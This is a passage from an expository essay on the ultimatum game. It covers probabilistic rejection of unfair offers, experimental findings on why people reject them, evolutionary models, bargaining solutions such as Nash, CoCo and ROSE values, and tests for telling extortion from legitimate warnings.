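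The Proposer expects about 56 cents if he offers 9 just under five times in nine, and a dollar if he always offers 9. He gives up the other 44 cents to avoid rewarding people who build such machines. Yudkowsky adds that this reasoning applies only if somebody designed the machine, not if it is a natural feature of the world. For example, a farmer shouldn't refuse a harvest because the field yielded too little grain.

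The Proposer can also use this rule against a Responder who rolls a die to decide whether to reject offers below her demand. In the discussion of *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), one commenter considers a Responder who demands 8 and applies the usual formula to anything less. The commenter recommends offering 8 only rarely, but the Proposer can offer it almost half the time, and 5 otherwise, and still leave her worse off than if she had asked for 5. She accepts an offer of 5 with a probability of about 2/5, so she expects about 2 dollars from it, compared with 8 from an offer of 8. If he made each offer half the time, she would expect about 5, the same as if she had asked for 5. He expects about 2 dollars from either offer, so he loses almost nothing by mixing them.

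The same method improves the result of the honest dispute between 5 and 6. An offer of 5 is worth about 4 dollars to the Responder, because she accepts it about 80 per cent of the time, and an offer of 6 is worth 6. If the Proposer offers 6 just under half the time, she expects almost 5 and he still expects about 4, as in Armstrong's arrangement. Two sincere bargainers who both randomise, with small margins, can therefore come close to that arrangement while still leaving anyone who exaggerates slightly worse off.

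### When the Proposer can try again

All these calculations assume that a rejection ends the bargaining. Suppose instead that the Proposer can improve his offer each time the Responder turns him down, and she applies the formula to every offer separately. He starts at $1, which she accepts with probability about 5/9. If she rejects it, he offers $2, then $3, then $4, and finally $5. They always reach a deal, so no money is lost, but he expects about $8.33 and she expects only $1.67.

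She might try to stop this by refusing any further unfair offer once she has rejected one. He could still open with 1 dollar and follow it with 5 if she rejected it. He would then expect 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22. In general, if a rejected Proposer can still get S − F by making a fair offer, he expects

a(S − x) + (1 − a)(S − F)

from trying x first. This is more than S − F if a is greater than zero, so any chance of accepting the unfair offer makes her exploitable.

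The Responder could refuse to deal with the Proposer again after rejecting an offer. But he may have an innocent reason for coming back, such as discovering that his alternatives are worse than he thought, and then both would miss a good deal. Or she could reject every unfair offer before his last one, and roll the die only for that. She would then need to know which offer is his last, and he has an incentive to claim that an early one is.

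Other trading partners cause a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky notes that a penalty has to leave the other side worse off given its alternatives. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price is no penalty if they can buy the other half from another seller at the same price. Similarly, a Proposer who loses nothing by offering 1 dollar to one Responder after another will soon find one whose die roll leads them to accept, so a 44 per cent chance of rejection does little to discourage him.

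### When some Responders are lenient

The formula also assumes that the Proposer faces a Responder who uses it. Yudkowsky considers what happens if some of the people he might meet are more forgiving. Suppose most Responders accept an offer of 3 with a probability of 70 per cent, which is worth 0.7 × $7 = $4.90 to the Proposer. A few "doves" accept it 90 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.9 × $7 = $6.30. If he can't tell them apart and a share d of Responders are doves, he does better to offer 3 than 5 when

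4.90(1 − d) + 6.30d > 5.

This simplifies to 1.40d > 0.10, so it takes only slightly more than one dove in 14 to make an unfair offer profitable.

The others can restore the deterrent by rejecting offers of 3 more often. If a fifth of Responders are doves, the rest can accept such offers at most about 67 per cent of the time, and if half are doves, about 53 per cent. If more than about 79 per cent are doves, even certain rejection by everyone else isn't enough. Comments on the 2013 post make the same point about concessions in general: the penalty for unfairness must be steep enough that demanding an unfair deal isn't worthwhile even if an occasional agent accepts one.

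When a Proposer makes a low offer out of honest disagreement, the stricter Responders lose more deals than the basic formula requires. Lenient Responders lose less when an unfair offer arrives, and they still receive fair offers as long as Proposers are deterred. Each Responder would therefore like to be lenient while the others are strict. If she is one of many and Proposers respond only to the average, the formula gives her no reason to be strict.

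### Who obeys the die?

Suppose the Responder is offered 4 dollars, decides to reject the offer if an ordinary die lands on six, and then rolls a six. She can still get the 4 dollars by ignoring the roll. Randomising reduces the average loss from a failed threat, but it gives a CDT agent no new reason to carry out the threat, so she takes the money. A Proposer who foresees this offers 1 dollar.

Schelling saw that a threatener who says she *may* act normally weakens her threat, since she admits that she can still back down. But a threat that leaves something to chance can work if the final decision is partly outside her control. A CDT Responder could arrange this before the offer by letting a machine cancel the deal with the required probability. She would then have no decision left to make when the die came up six. An updateless Responder doesn't need the machine, because she treats the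 roll as another observation and her policy already specifies a response to each combination of offer and roll.

The other side may still doubt that she rolls honestly. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes giving a boss a list of probabilities of staying, before a performance review: 100 per cent after the highest possible rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one, and 50 per cent if put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to make it verifiable by fixing a random number in advance, but the boss thought this unnecessary. Both worked in financial risk, and a commenter warned that in most other jobs the scheme would look like a nasty trick and destroy trust.

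Watching a Responder's choices is a slow way to catch her cheating. At first, a Responder who always accepts offers of 4 looks just like an honest one who has been rolling low numbers. An honest Responder who rejects each such offer with probability one in six has a 16 per cent chance of accepting ten in a row.

Wolitzky (2022) found in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* that what each side can see also matters when the uncertainty is about the offer itself. In his model, the Responder sees only a noisy signal of the claimant's demand. The two sides therefore sometimes end up in conflict even though they know each other's preferences perfectly, and the noisier the signal, the greater the risk. If they play repeatedly and the claimant can also see the signal, the Responder can deter aggressive demands and they can avoid conflict. If only the Responder can see it, deterrence may be impossible.

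## Why do people reject unfair offers?

Human Responders often refuse offers that a CDT agent who wanted only money would accept. They did so in the Cologne experiment that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, whose results Falk summarises in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Among 21 pairs of players with up to 10 German marks to divide, seven Proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37 per cent. A week later, with experienced players, only two Proposers offered half and the average offer fell to 32 per cent. Responders rejected five of those 21 later offers.

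Tisserand's meta-analysis of three decades of ultimatum experiments combines 97 results from 42 articles and finds an average offer of 42.3 per cent. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, and that acceptance quickly approaches zero for offers below 20 per cent. Proposers offer less when they have paid for their role. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, Proposers paid about twice as much as Responders and offered about a third of the money instead of half.

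### How much does an unfair offer earn?

*Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) reports acceptance rates at each offer. In its second study, 306 students at a Californian university each responded to 20 offers from a pot of $10, four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. The researchers told them that a random subset of participants would be paid according to their decisions.

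We can calculate a Proposer's average earnings from these rates. The last column gives the acceptance rate below which each unfair offer is unprofitable. These limits are slightly lower than the earlier ones because the students turned down 4 per cent of equal offers, which makes an offer of 5 worth only $4.80.

| Offer | Students accepted | Proposer expects | Limit for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
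| 5 | 96% | $4.80 | – |
| 4 | 79% | $4.74 | 80% |
| 3 | 45% | $3.15 | 69% |
| 2 | 27% | $2.16 | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | $1.80 | 53% |

At an offer of 4, the students were within one percentage point of the limit. They rejected lower offers much more often than was needed to deter them. If they had accepted just under 69 per cent of offers of 3, Proposers would still have had no reason to offer 3, and the students would have earned about 70 cents more per offer.

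Yudkowsky suggests that such harshness may make sense if some Responders are lenient, since the others then have to be stricter. This can explain why some students were harsher than the limit, but not why the average was, because the rates in the table already include the lenient students.

The procedure may explain part of it. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students from the same pool received a single offer of 2, and 54 per cent accepted it, twice the rate in the second study. At that rate, an offer of 2 is worth $4.34 to the Proposer, much closer to the limit. Perhaps an offer of 2 looks worse to someone who has also seen offers of 5. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, De Neys and colleagues (2011) found acceptance rates similar to those in the table, or lower: 98 per cent for equal splits, 45 per cent for offers of 3, 17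 per cent for offers of 2 and 11 per cent for offers of 1.

The spread of the answers suggests that the table's smooth decline in acceptance comes mainly from differences between people, rather than from each student rolling a die, as in probabilistic rejection. If every student had independently accepted each offer of 1 with a probability of 20 per cent, the share that each accepted out of four would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. The actual figure was 0.38, close to the maximum of 0.40, which would occur if a fifth of the students accepted all four offers and the rest accepted none. So most students gave the same answer each time. A Proposer who doesn't know which kind of person he has met still faces the same odds as he would if every student rolled a die.

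### Are the rejections mistakes?

Perhaps Responders want only money but sometimes fail to see how to get it. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, test this with a *quantal response equilibrium*, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players usually choose the option that pays more but sometimes err, especially when little is at stake. The probability that a Responder accepts an offer of x is then

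e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + 1),

where λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At x = 0 the formula gives one half, because she has no reason to prefer either answer. For every positive offer it gives more than one half. However careless she is, she should therefore accept 1 dollar more often than she rejects it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from several experiments and found a range of low offers that people rejected more often than they accepted. The students in the table did the same with offers of 1, 2 and 3. When experimenters instead ask for the lowest offer a person would accept, people name amounts between a quarter and a half of the pot more often than amounts below a quarter. The model predicts that zero should be the most common answer and that higher answers should be steadily rarer. Random error therefore cannot produce the observed answers in people who want only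 money.

People may also reject unfair offers because they don't stop to think. Calvillo and Burgeno gave their students a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Students with higher scores accepted more offers, but the correlation was only 0.14, and even the highest-scoring group accepted only about a quarter of the offers of 1. Calvillo and Burgeno also cite a study by Knoch and colleagues, in which people accepted more unfair offers when a part of the brain thought to restrain selfish impulses was disrupted. This suggests that rejecting an offer can also take self-control.

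### Caring about what the other side gets

If Responders are neither confused nor careless, they may want something besides money. The best-known model of this is Fehr and Schmidt's (1999), in which people dislike inequality. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, give its form for two players. If player i gets xᵢ and player j gets xⱼ, player i's utility is

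Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The weight α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and can be read as envy. The weight β measures how much she minds having more, and can be read as guilt.

A Responder who accepts an offer of x below 5 ends up 10 − 2x dollars behind, so her utility is x − α(10 − 2x). If she rejects it, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. If α is 1, accepting 4 gives her a utility of 4 − 2 = 2, so she accepts. Accepting 3 would give her 3 − 4 = −1, so she rejects it, and she also rejects 2 and 1.

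CDT recommends these rejections because they cause an outcome the Responder prefers, so she needs no deposit, vow or policy to make them. In Schelling's terms, her announcement that she will reject 3 is a warning. But her envy doesn't get her an equal split. A Proposer who wants only money will offer her 4, which she would reject only if α were greater than 2.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution to match earlier ultimatum experiments, in which α is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for another 30 per cent, 1 for another 30 per cent and 4 for the remaining 10 per cent. This implies that 90 per cent of people accept an offer of 4, 60 per cent an offer of 3, and 30 per cent an offer of 2 or 1. The students in the table rejected offers somewhat more often, but their acceptance rates fell in much the same way as offers shrank. Nunnari and Pozzi combined estimates from 40 articles and found an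 average α of 0.467. A Responder with that α would reject offers of 1 and 2 and accept 3.

Fehr and Schmidt's model does not explain why Responders' decisions depend on what else the Proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let Proposers choose between two splits. One was always 8 for the Proposer and 2 for the Responder, and the other varied. The 8:2 split was rejected by 44 per cent of Responders when the alternative was 5:5, 27 per cent when it was 2:8, 18 per cent when it was also 8:2, so the Proposer had no real choice, and 9 per cent when it was 10:0. In the model, a Responder should give the same answer in all four cases, because she compares 2 − 6α with zero each time.

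Voslinsky, Lahav and Azar (2021), in *Does a second offer that becomes irrelevant affect fairness perceptions*, found a similar effect with a different method. They asked 203 students to imagine a Proposer who seals two offers. The Responder picks one without seeing either, and can then accept or reject only that one. Most students were more willing to accept the offer they had picked if the other one was generous, even though they could no longer have it. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people judge an offer partly by what it reveals about the person who made it.

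One can repair the preference explanation by supposing that Responders want to punish unkind intentions as well as inequality, and some later versions of the model add terms for reciprocity. A CDT Responder with such preferences would reject 8:2 when the Proposer could have been fair and accept it when he couldn't. But the more things we allow her to care about, the less we can learn from her choices about whether she reasons causally.

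### Anger as a commitment device

Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions such as anger help people by committing them to acts that are against their interests at the time. If the Proposer can see that a Responder tends to get angry at low offers, he will make a better one. Her temper then serves the same purpose as a deposit she would lose by accepting a low offer, but she doesn't have to put up any money. This works only if she can't suppress her anger when she is offered 1.

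*Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020) reviews several experiments that support this idea. Pillutla and Murnighan found that Responders' reports of anger predicted rejection better than their judgements of unfairness did. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that people who rejected low offers had angry facial expressions. They also found that observers could use photographs of Responders, taken before the Responders knew anything about the game, to predict better than chance who would reject a greedy offer. Frank's account needs this kind of evidence, because a Responder's temper can win better offers only if other people can detect it.

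Anger also fades, and studies reviewed by Aina and colleagues found that Responders accept more low offers when they have to wait before answering, and reject more when they have to answer quickly. Xiao and Houser found that Responders reject less often if they can send the Proposer an angry message. Neither a delay nor a message changes the amounts of money at stake, so neither should matter to someone who rejects offers only because they dislike inequality.

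Aina and colleagues studied a simplified game in which the Proposer chose between a roughly equal split and a greedy offer. Some Responders said beforehand what they would do if the offer was greedy, and others decided after seeing it. Those who had seen the offer rejected it more often. They were also more likely to reject if they had expected to be treated fairly. Raising the amount that the Responder would have received from the equal split should have made the greedy offer more frustrating, but it had no significant effect.

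In the usual credibility problem, a Responder is less willing to reject once the offer has arrived. The Responders in this experiment were more willing, as one would expect if anger makes people punish when they hadn't planned to. This result is uncertain because Aina and colleagues describe earlier comparisons as mixed, and pooled results from 37 papers showed the opposite, with Responders less willing to accept when they answered in advance. An answer stated privately in advance also isn't a threat, since the Proposer doesn't hear it before he makes his offer.

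*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) reports the result that is hardest for the alternatives to Frank's account to explain. The experiment used an *impunity game*, in which a Responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the Proposer keeps his. In one version, the Proposer never learned that she had rejected it. Between 30 and 40 per cent of Responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. Envy cannot explain this, because a Responder offered 2 dollars out of 10 ends up 6 dollars behind the Proposer if she accepts and 8 dollars behind if she rejects. In the version where the Proposer never learned of the rejection, it could not deter him or express anything to him either.

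*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026) reviews studies of several variants of the game and reports that people are least likely to reject unfair offers in impunity games, where the Proposer keeps his share even if the Responder rejects. So many Responders do consider what rejection will do to the Proposer. Those who reject anyway may be angry, or may think that taking the money would be beneath them. A CDT agent that values self-respect could reject for the same reason.

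### How could rejection have evolved?

If anger explains why people reject unfair offers, it is still unclear why that anger persists, because people who reject offers out of anger end up with less than people who accept them. Over many generations, natural selection should favour people who accept every offer. Social learning should have the same effect if people copy whoever earns most.

In some evolutionary models, selection against rejection is weak. A Responder who refuses 1 dollar loses only that dollar, while a Proposer who offers 1 dollar when 2 would have been accepted loses the 8 dollars it would have kept. Selection therefore favors higher offers more strongly than it favors lower demands, and a steady supply of new mutants can keep some rejection in the population. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that in two well-known models of this type, the result came mostly from the way new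 mutants arose. The models drew each mutant's minimum acceptable offer at random from the whole range, so the average mutant demanded half the pot. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ only slightly from their parents, offers and demands fell substantially. These models also predict that the lowest demands are the most common, but in fact they are not.

*Changing behaviour under unfairness* (Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente, 2024) models a race between a population of Proposers and a population of Responders. With our numbers, Proposers offer either a fair 5 or an unfair 1, and Responders either accept both offers or reject the 1. As long as anyone offers 1, Responders who accept both earn more than those who reject it, so their share grows. But fair Proposers earn more than unfair ones while fewer than 5/9 of Responders accept both. The same 5/9 limit applies to the probability of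 accepting 1 when a Responder rejects probabilistically.

If enough Responders start out willing to reject unfair offers, those offers disappear before the rejecters do. Willingness to reject then no longer lowers a Responder's payoff, and at least 4/9 of Responders remain willing. If too few start out willing, eventually every Proposer offers 1 and every Responder accepts. Rejecters never earn more than other Responders in this model, so they survive only if unfair offers disappear in time. If a few Proposers kept offering 1 by mistake, the share of rejecters would keep shrinking.

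Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a good explanation has to include some way for rejecters to benefit. They build on a model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) in which Proposers can sometimes find out the least that a Responder will accept. Responders known to accept low offers then receive more of them, so a Responder can gain from being disposed to reject low offers, even though each rejection gives up the money offered. An updateless Responder considers the same trade-off, but selection could favour this disposition without anyone reasoning about it.

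### Do people act on a policy?

Yudkowsky thinks that people in these experiments behave much as rational agents would if they understood each other's algorithms. People can't read one another's code, but he suggests they may know roughly what kinds of people they are likely to meet, or have instincts that evolved to suit such an equilibrium. He points to the experiments that limit the Proposer's options. If the Proposer cannot offer more than 2, a policy of rejecting 2 could not get the Responder a better offer, so an LDT agent accepts it, as do most people.

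The results of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher only partly fit this idea. In one game the Proposer could give the Responder either 2 dollars or 8, and in another either 2 or 5. A Responder who wanted only money, and thought the Proposer could predict her, would have more reason to reject 2 in the first game, because the threat could gain her 6 dollars instead of 3. Yet people rejected 2 less often in that game. They seem to punish a Proposer for refusing them a fair share, but not for refusing to make an unfair sacrifice. An LDT agent might do this if she had already settled on 5 as a fair share, but the theory doesn't imply that she should settle on it.

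Other findings are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view, because someone who rejects as part of a policy to secure better offers has no reason to change her answer after a short wait, or to reject when the Proposer will lose nothing and never find out. A defender of his view can plausibly reply that instincts are crude, so anger that evolved to deter people will sometimes arise where it deters nobody. But this reply brings his explanation very close to Frank's. The policy would then come from the process that shaped the Responder, and she may simply be doing what she feels like doing, as CDT would recommend given her feelings.

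Güth and Kocher say that the experiments refute the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but not necessarily rationality in a broader sense. The experiments are hard to use to settle the dispute between decision theories because an experimenter controls the money but not what people want. A CDT Responder who enjoys punishing meanness and an LDT Responder who wants only money can both reject 1 from a Proposer who was free to offer 5, and both can accept 2 from a Proposer who had no choice. In these experiments, a low offer is mean because the Proposer was free to choose, and that same freedom allows the Responder's policy to influence the offer.

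An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting Proposers divide the money in the belief that Responders have no say, then giving the Responders a veto. A Responder who enjoys punishing meanness would reject an offer of 1, because it would still be mean. An LDT Responder who wanted only money would accept it, because a Proposer who didn't know she could refuse would have made the same offer whatever her policy was.

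## Which demands are fair, and which are extortion?

A Responder who rejects unfair offers has to know which offers are unfair, and neither probabilistic rejection nor LDT defines unfairness. She may also have to answer a Proposer who objects that her threat is a kind of extortion.

### How to calculate a fair share

A *bargaining solution* is a rule for picking one agreement out of all those that two sides could reach. The best known is the one that Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He describes each agreement by its *utility* to each side, a number that measures how much that side wants it. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains,

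(u₁ − t₁)(u₂ − t₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the agreement, and t₁ and t₂ are their utilities at the no-deal point.

Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions. The two sides never choose an agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Changing the units in which we measure either side's utility doesn't change the agreement. Nor does removing options they would not have chosen. When both sides want only money and value every dollar equally, the solution is an equal split, because 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4. This gives some support to the fair share of 5 we have been using.

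The result changes if the Responder values each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose x dollars are worth √x to her, so 4 dollars are worth only twice as much as 1, while the Proposer still values every dollar equally. The product is now (10 − x)√x, which is about 11.2 for an equal split. Moving one dollar from her to him raises his gain by 20 per cent and lowers hers by about 11 per cent, so the product rises to 12. The product is highest when 10 − x = 2x, which gives her $3.33.

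Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of four conditions. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of its maximum utility, which is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. In our example, the maximum is 10 for the Proposer and √10 for the Responder. Setting (10 − x)/10 equal to √x/√10 gives the Responder $3.82, and each side gets about 62 per cent of its maximum utility.

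According to Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, the objection to Nash's solution was that it lacks monotonicity, meaning that a side can lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose two sides can have utilities of (100, 0), (75, 75) or (0, 100), or choose among these at random. Nash's solution is (75, 75). Then (100, 70) becomes available too, so whatever the first side gets, the second can have at least as much as before. But Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), because the product of the utilities is 7,000 there and only 5,625 at (75, 75), and the second side loses 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both sides go up from 75 to about 77.

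The *Shapley value* divides money instead of utility. Each party gets the average amount of money it adds by joining the deal, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. In the ultimatum game, whoever joins second adds the whole 10 dollars, so each party gets 5, regardless of how much either values a dollar. The method also works for larger groups. In Yudkowsky's used-car example, adding a rival buyer who would pay 7,500 dollars would raise the seller's share of the 3,000-dollar gain from 1,500 to about 1,917. The first buyer would get about 667 and the rival about 417, even though the rival never gets the car.

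Nash's solution gives the Responder so little because the square root makes her risk-averse. She would be just as happy with a certain $2.50 as with an even chance of $10. A risk-averse person might do badly in real haggling, but if she values her first few dollars so highly because she is poor, one could argue that a fair split would give her more than $5. Nash also assumed that each side knows the other's preferences. If the Proposer had to ask the Responder for hers, she would get more by saying that she valued every dollar equally.

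Bargainers who sincerely disagree about these rules can lose many deals. Suppose the Proposer follows Nash and offers $3.33, while the Responder regards $5 as fair. By the earlier formula, she can accept at most 5/6.67, or 75 per cent, of the time, so they lose at least a quarter of their deals even though neither is trying to exploit the other. If she followed Kalai and Smorodinsky instead, she could accept about 93 per cent of the time.

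### Is rejecting an offer a form of extortion?

The Responder will give up a dollar unless the Proposer offers her more, and a blackmailer will publish a secret unless his victim pays him. Supporters of LDT have a particular reason to distinguish the two, because many of them say that a rational agent does not give in to threats. If the Responder's refusal were a threat of that kind, an LDT Proposer would ignore it and offer $1.

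One proposed test for extortion, which we can call the *cost test*, is whether carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than if she had never made it. A participant in an online discussion of logical decision theory (LDT) uses this test to explain why we should still pay our mortgages. A lender repossesses a house to get its money back, so it would do so even if it had no hope of influencing the borrower.

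The *no-deal test* is whether the threatened act would leave the victim worse off than if the threatener had left him alone. In the ultimatum game, a victim who is left alone gets the no-deal payoff of zero.

Finally, we can ask whether the only purpose of the threatened act is to change somebody's behaviour. Elhauge's *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016) makes this question precise for contract law. It calls a threat *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened if nobody could make the threat. Otherwise, it is an *uncontrived warning*. Forbidding a contrived threat protects the victim because the act then does not happen, but if the law forbade an uncontrived warning, the act would still happen, even though both sides would have preferred a deal. The test depends on what the threatener would have done, so a court does not have to work out her motives.

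The table applies the three tests to five cases.

| Act | Costs the threatener? | Victim worse off than if left alone? | Contrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder refuses 1 dollar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lender repossesses at a profit | No | No | No |
| Lender repossesses at a loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blackmailer publishes for no gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporter publishes a story he could sell | No | Yes | No |

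Under the cost test and Elhauge's test, the Responder is in the same category as the blackmailer, because refusing the dollar costs her money and she would take it if she could not influence what anyone offered. Only the no-deal test distinguishes them, because a refusal leaves the Proposer no worse off than if he had never met her.

If the legal costs of repossessing the house are higher than its price, the lender repossesses only to keep other borrowers paying. Two of the tests then count the repossession as a threat, though the borrower agreed to it and would not have received a loan otherwise. The no-deal test is hard to apply here because the borrower is much worse off than he was the day before the repossession, but no worse off than if he had never taken out the loan, unless he has already paid several years of instalments.

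Elhauge describes an unusual kind of blackmailer, a reporter who offers to suppress a story he would otherwise publish. The victim would rather pay than have the story published, and it would have been published without the offer, so Elhauge thinks the deal does not coerce the victim. Courts may still refuse to enforce the deal because it keeps information from other people, especially if the story is about a crime.

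A Responder might try to get around the cost test by putting down a deposit that she loses if she backs down, which in Schelling's terms turns her threat into a warning. Elhauge would still call the threat contrived, because she would not have made the deposit if she couldn't have used it to threaten anyone. If the deposit made her threat legitimate, an extortionist could make any threat legitimate by first arranging to suffer if he backed down.

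The no-deal test gives the most natural answer about refusing $1, but it also permits greedy demands. A Responder who insists on $9 and refuses $8 leaves the Proposer with nothing, just as she would by refusing $1. The test can separate blackmail from hard bargaining, but it can't be used to determine how hard a bargain is fair.

Elhauge's test works better where there is already a normal price. If a doctor demanded a billion dollars to save Bill Gates in an emergency room, her threat to walk away would be contrived, because she would otherwise have treated him at her usual rate. In 1849, three whaling ships found another stranded on Arctic rocks just before winter and bought its oil for very little. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The law of salvage already set a price at which the rescuers would have taken the oil, so their threat to leave it behind was also contrived.

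The ultimatum game has no such price. If the Responder's threat to refuse 1 dollar is contrived, so is the Proposer's insistence on keeping 9, because he would pay her more if he could not hold out. Elhauge accepts that both sides make contrived threats in such bargaining, and concludes that his test gives neither a reason to cancel the deal. We could instead measure the victim's loss from what he is morally owed, a baseline the philosopher Robert Nozick included in his account of coercion. The Responder would then take something the Proposer was owed if she refused 8, but not if she refused 1. But we have to know the fair share before we can apply this baseline, and Elhauge complains that Nozick never defined what is morally required.

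### When threats determine the no-deal point

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither side could affect the other without the other's consent, so the no-deal point was fixed. He dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where each side first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. These two choices set the no-deal point, which Nash's solution then uses to determine the deal. Each side therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the deal.

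Suppose both sides value every dollar equally and the Responder acquires a way to cost the Proposer 6 dollars, at no cost to herself. The no-deal point moves from (0, 0) to (−6, 0), with the Proposer's payoff first. A deal now gains them 16 dollars in total, or 8 each, so the Responder gets 8 and the Proposer gets −6 + 8 = 2. In general, a threat that would cost him h dollars and her c dollars raises her share by (h − c)/2, so it helps her whenever h is greater than c.

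Neither side in this model carries out its threat if the two agree, but each has to believe that the other would if they didn't, so the problem of the failed threat arises here too. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, regard enforcing threats as a problem for Nash's version, but a much smaller one in repeated games where the parties can sign contracts.

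Kalai and Kalai point out that the main bargaining solutions agree if both sides value money linearly and can make binding agreements and pay each other. They call this shared solution the *CoCo value*, for "cooperative-competitive". It does not apply to our Responder with square-root utility, because she does not value money linearly.

In their example, two hot-dog sellers can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn 300 and 100 dollars. They would earn the most in total, 680 dollars, if the first went to the beach and the second went to the airport.

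To find the CoCo value, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two simpler ones. In the competitive game, the first seller gets half the difference between their earnings and the second loses the same amount. With best play, both choose the beach, and the game is worth 100 dollars to the first seller and −100 to the second. In the cooperative game, each gets half of their total earnings, which is at most 340 dollars. Adding the values of the two games gives the first seller 440 dollars and the second 240. To reach this split, the first seller earns 600 dollars at the beach and pays the second 160. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) uses a similar decomposition to pick out Nash's solution from all those that do not depend on the units of utility.

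In the competitive game, hurting the other side is as good as helping oneself. The online author Diffractor objects to this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. If you invent something that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles you to $500 for not using it, even if you have no other interest in using it. Dividing gains this way gives each side a reason to invent worse and worse weapons.

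Kalai and Kalai showed that the CoCo value follows from five conditions, so anyone who rejects it has to give up at least one. Diffractor gives up the condition that a player never loses by gaining an extra option. Kalai and Kalai think it natural for an arbiter to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them. But suppose one of the two drivers racing towards each other has no steering wheel. Any sensible opponent will swerve. Giving her a steering wheel could hurt her, because the opponent could then demand that she swerve some of the time. You might also pay a lot to someone who was bound to hurt you through no fault of anyone's, but refuse to pay someone who could easily choose not to hurt you.

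Diffractor suggests taking the no-deal point from a *correlated equilibrium*, in which both sides follow instructions drawn from a shared source of randomness and neither could gain by disobeying. The two sides would then split any further gain equally. If talks broke down, each would want to do what it had said it would. But there are usually many such equilibria and no obvious way to choose a fair one.

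A commenter objects that this proposal assumes agents who reconsider their plans. A UDT agent can adopt a policy of doing something harsh if talks fail, and will follow through, so the harsh act may be a realistic no-deal point. But the other side can also be updateless and adopt a policy of paying nothing to anyone who arms themselves in order to be paid.

### A value that resists threats

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Suppose a man can put either a workshop or a garden on his land. The workshop is worth 10 dollars to him and nothing to his neighbour, and the garden is worth 7 to him and 6 to her. She can influence his choice only by paying him. The garden is worth more in total, 13 dollars to the workshop's 10. Under the ROSE value, she pays him 3 dollars, which makes the garden as good for him as the workshop, plus a cent to persuade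 him. He ends up with about 10 dollars of value and she with about 3.

Under the CoCo value, they would share the gain from choosing the garden, so he would end up with $11.50. If he could also build a pigsty, worth $4 to him and −$10 to her, it would be his best threat under the CoCo value, even though he would never build it for its own sake. She would then have to pay him $6.50 to plant the garden, and would end up 50 cents worse off than if he had built the workshop. The pigsty does not affect the ROSE value, which still gives him $10 and her $3.

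Diffractor proves that in cases like this, where one side acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only one that meets five conditions:

1. Each side gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.
2. The two sides never settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
3. Duplicate options make no difference.
4. The side that acts never loses by gaining an option.
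5. A costless means of destroying the other side's utility makes no difference.

If both sides can act, the ROSE value averages over which of them goes first. The one who goes first chooses an act, expects the other to respond selfishly, and pays just enough to get the response that is best for the two together. Let E₁ be the most that side 1 can gain in this way, E₂ the most that side 2 can gain, and M the greatest total they can reach. Side 1 then gets

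½M + ½(E₁ − E₂).

In the garden example, M is 13, E is 3 for the neighbour and 10 for the owner, and the formula gives her 3 dollars as before. Diffractor also extends the value to any number of players and proves that it keeps several of these properties. However, Diffractor has no equally convincing proof that it is the only possible value in general.

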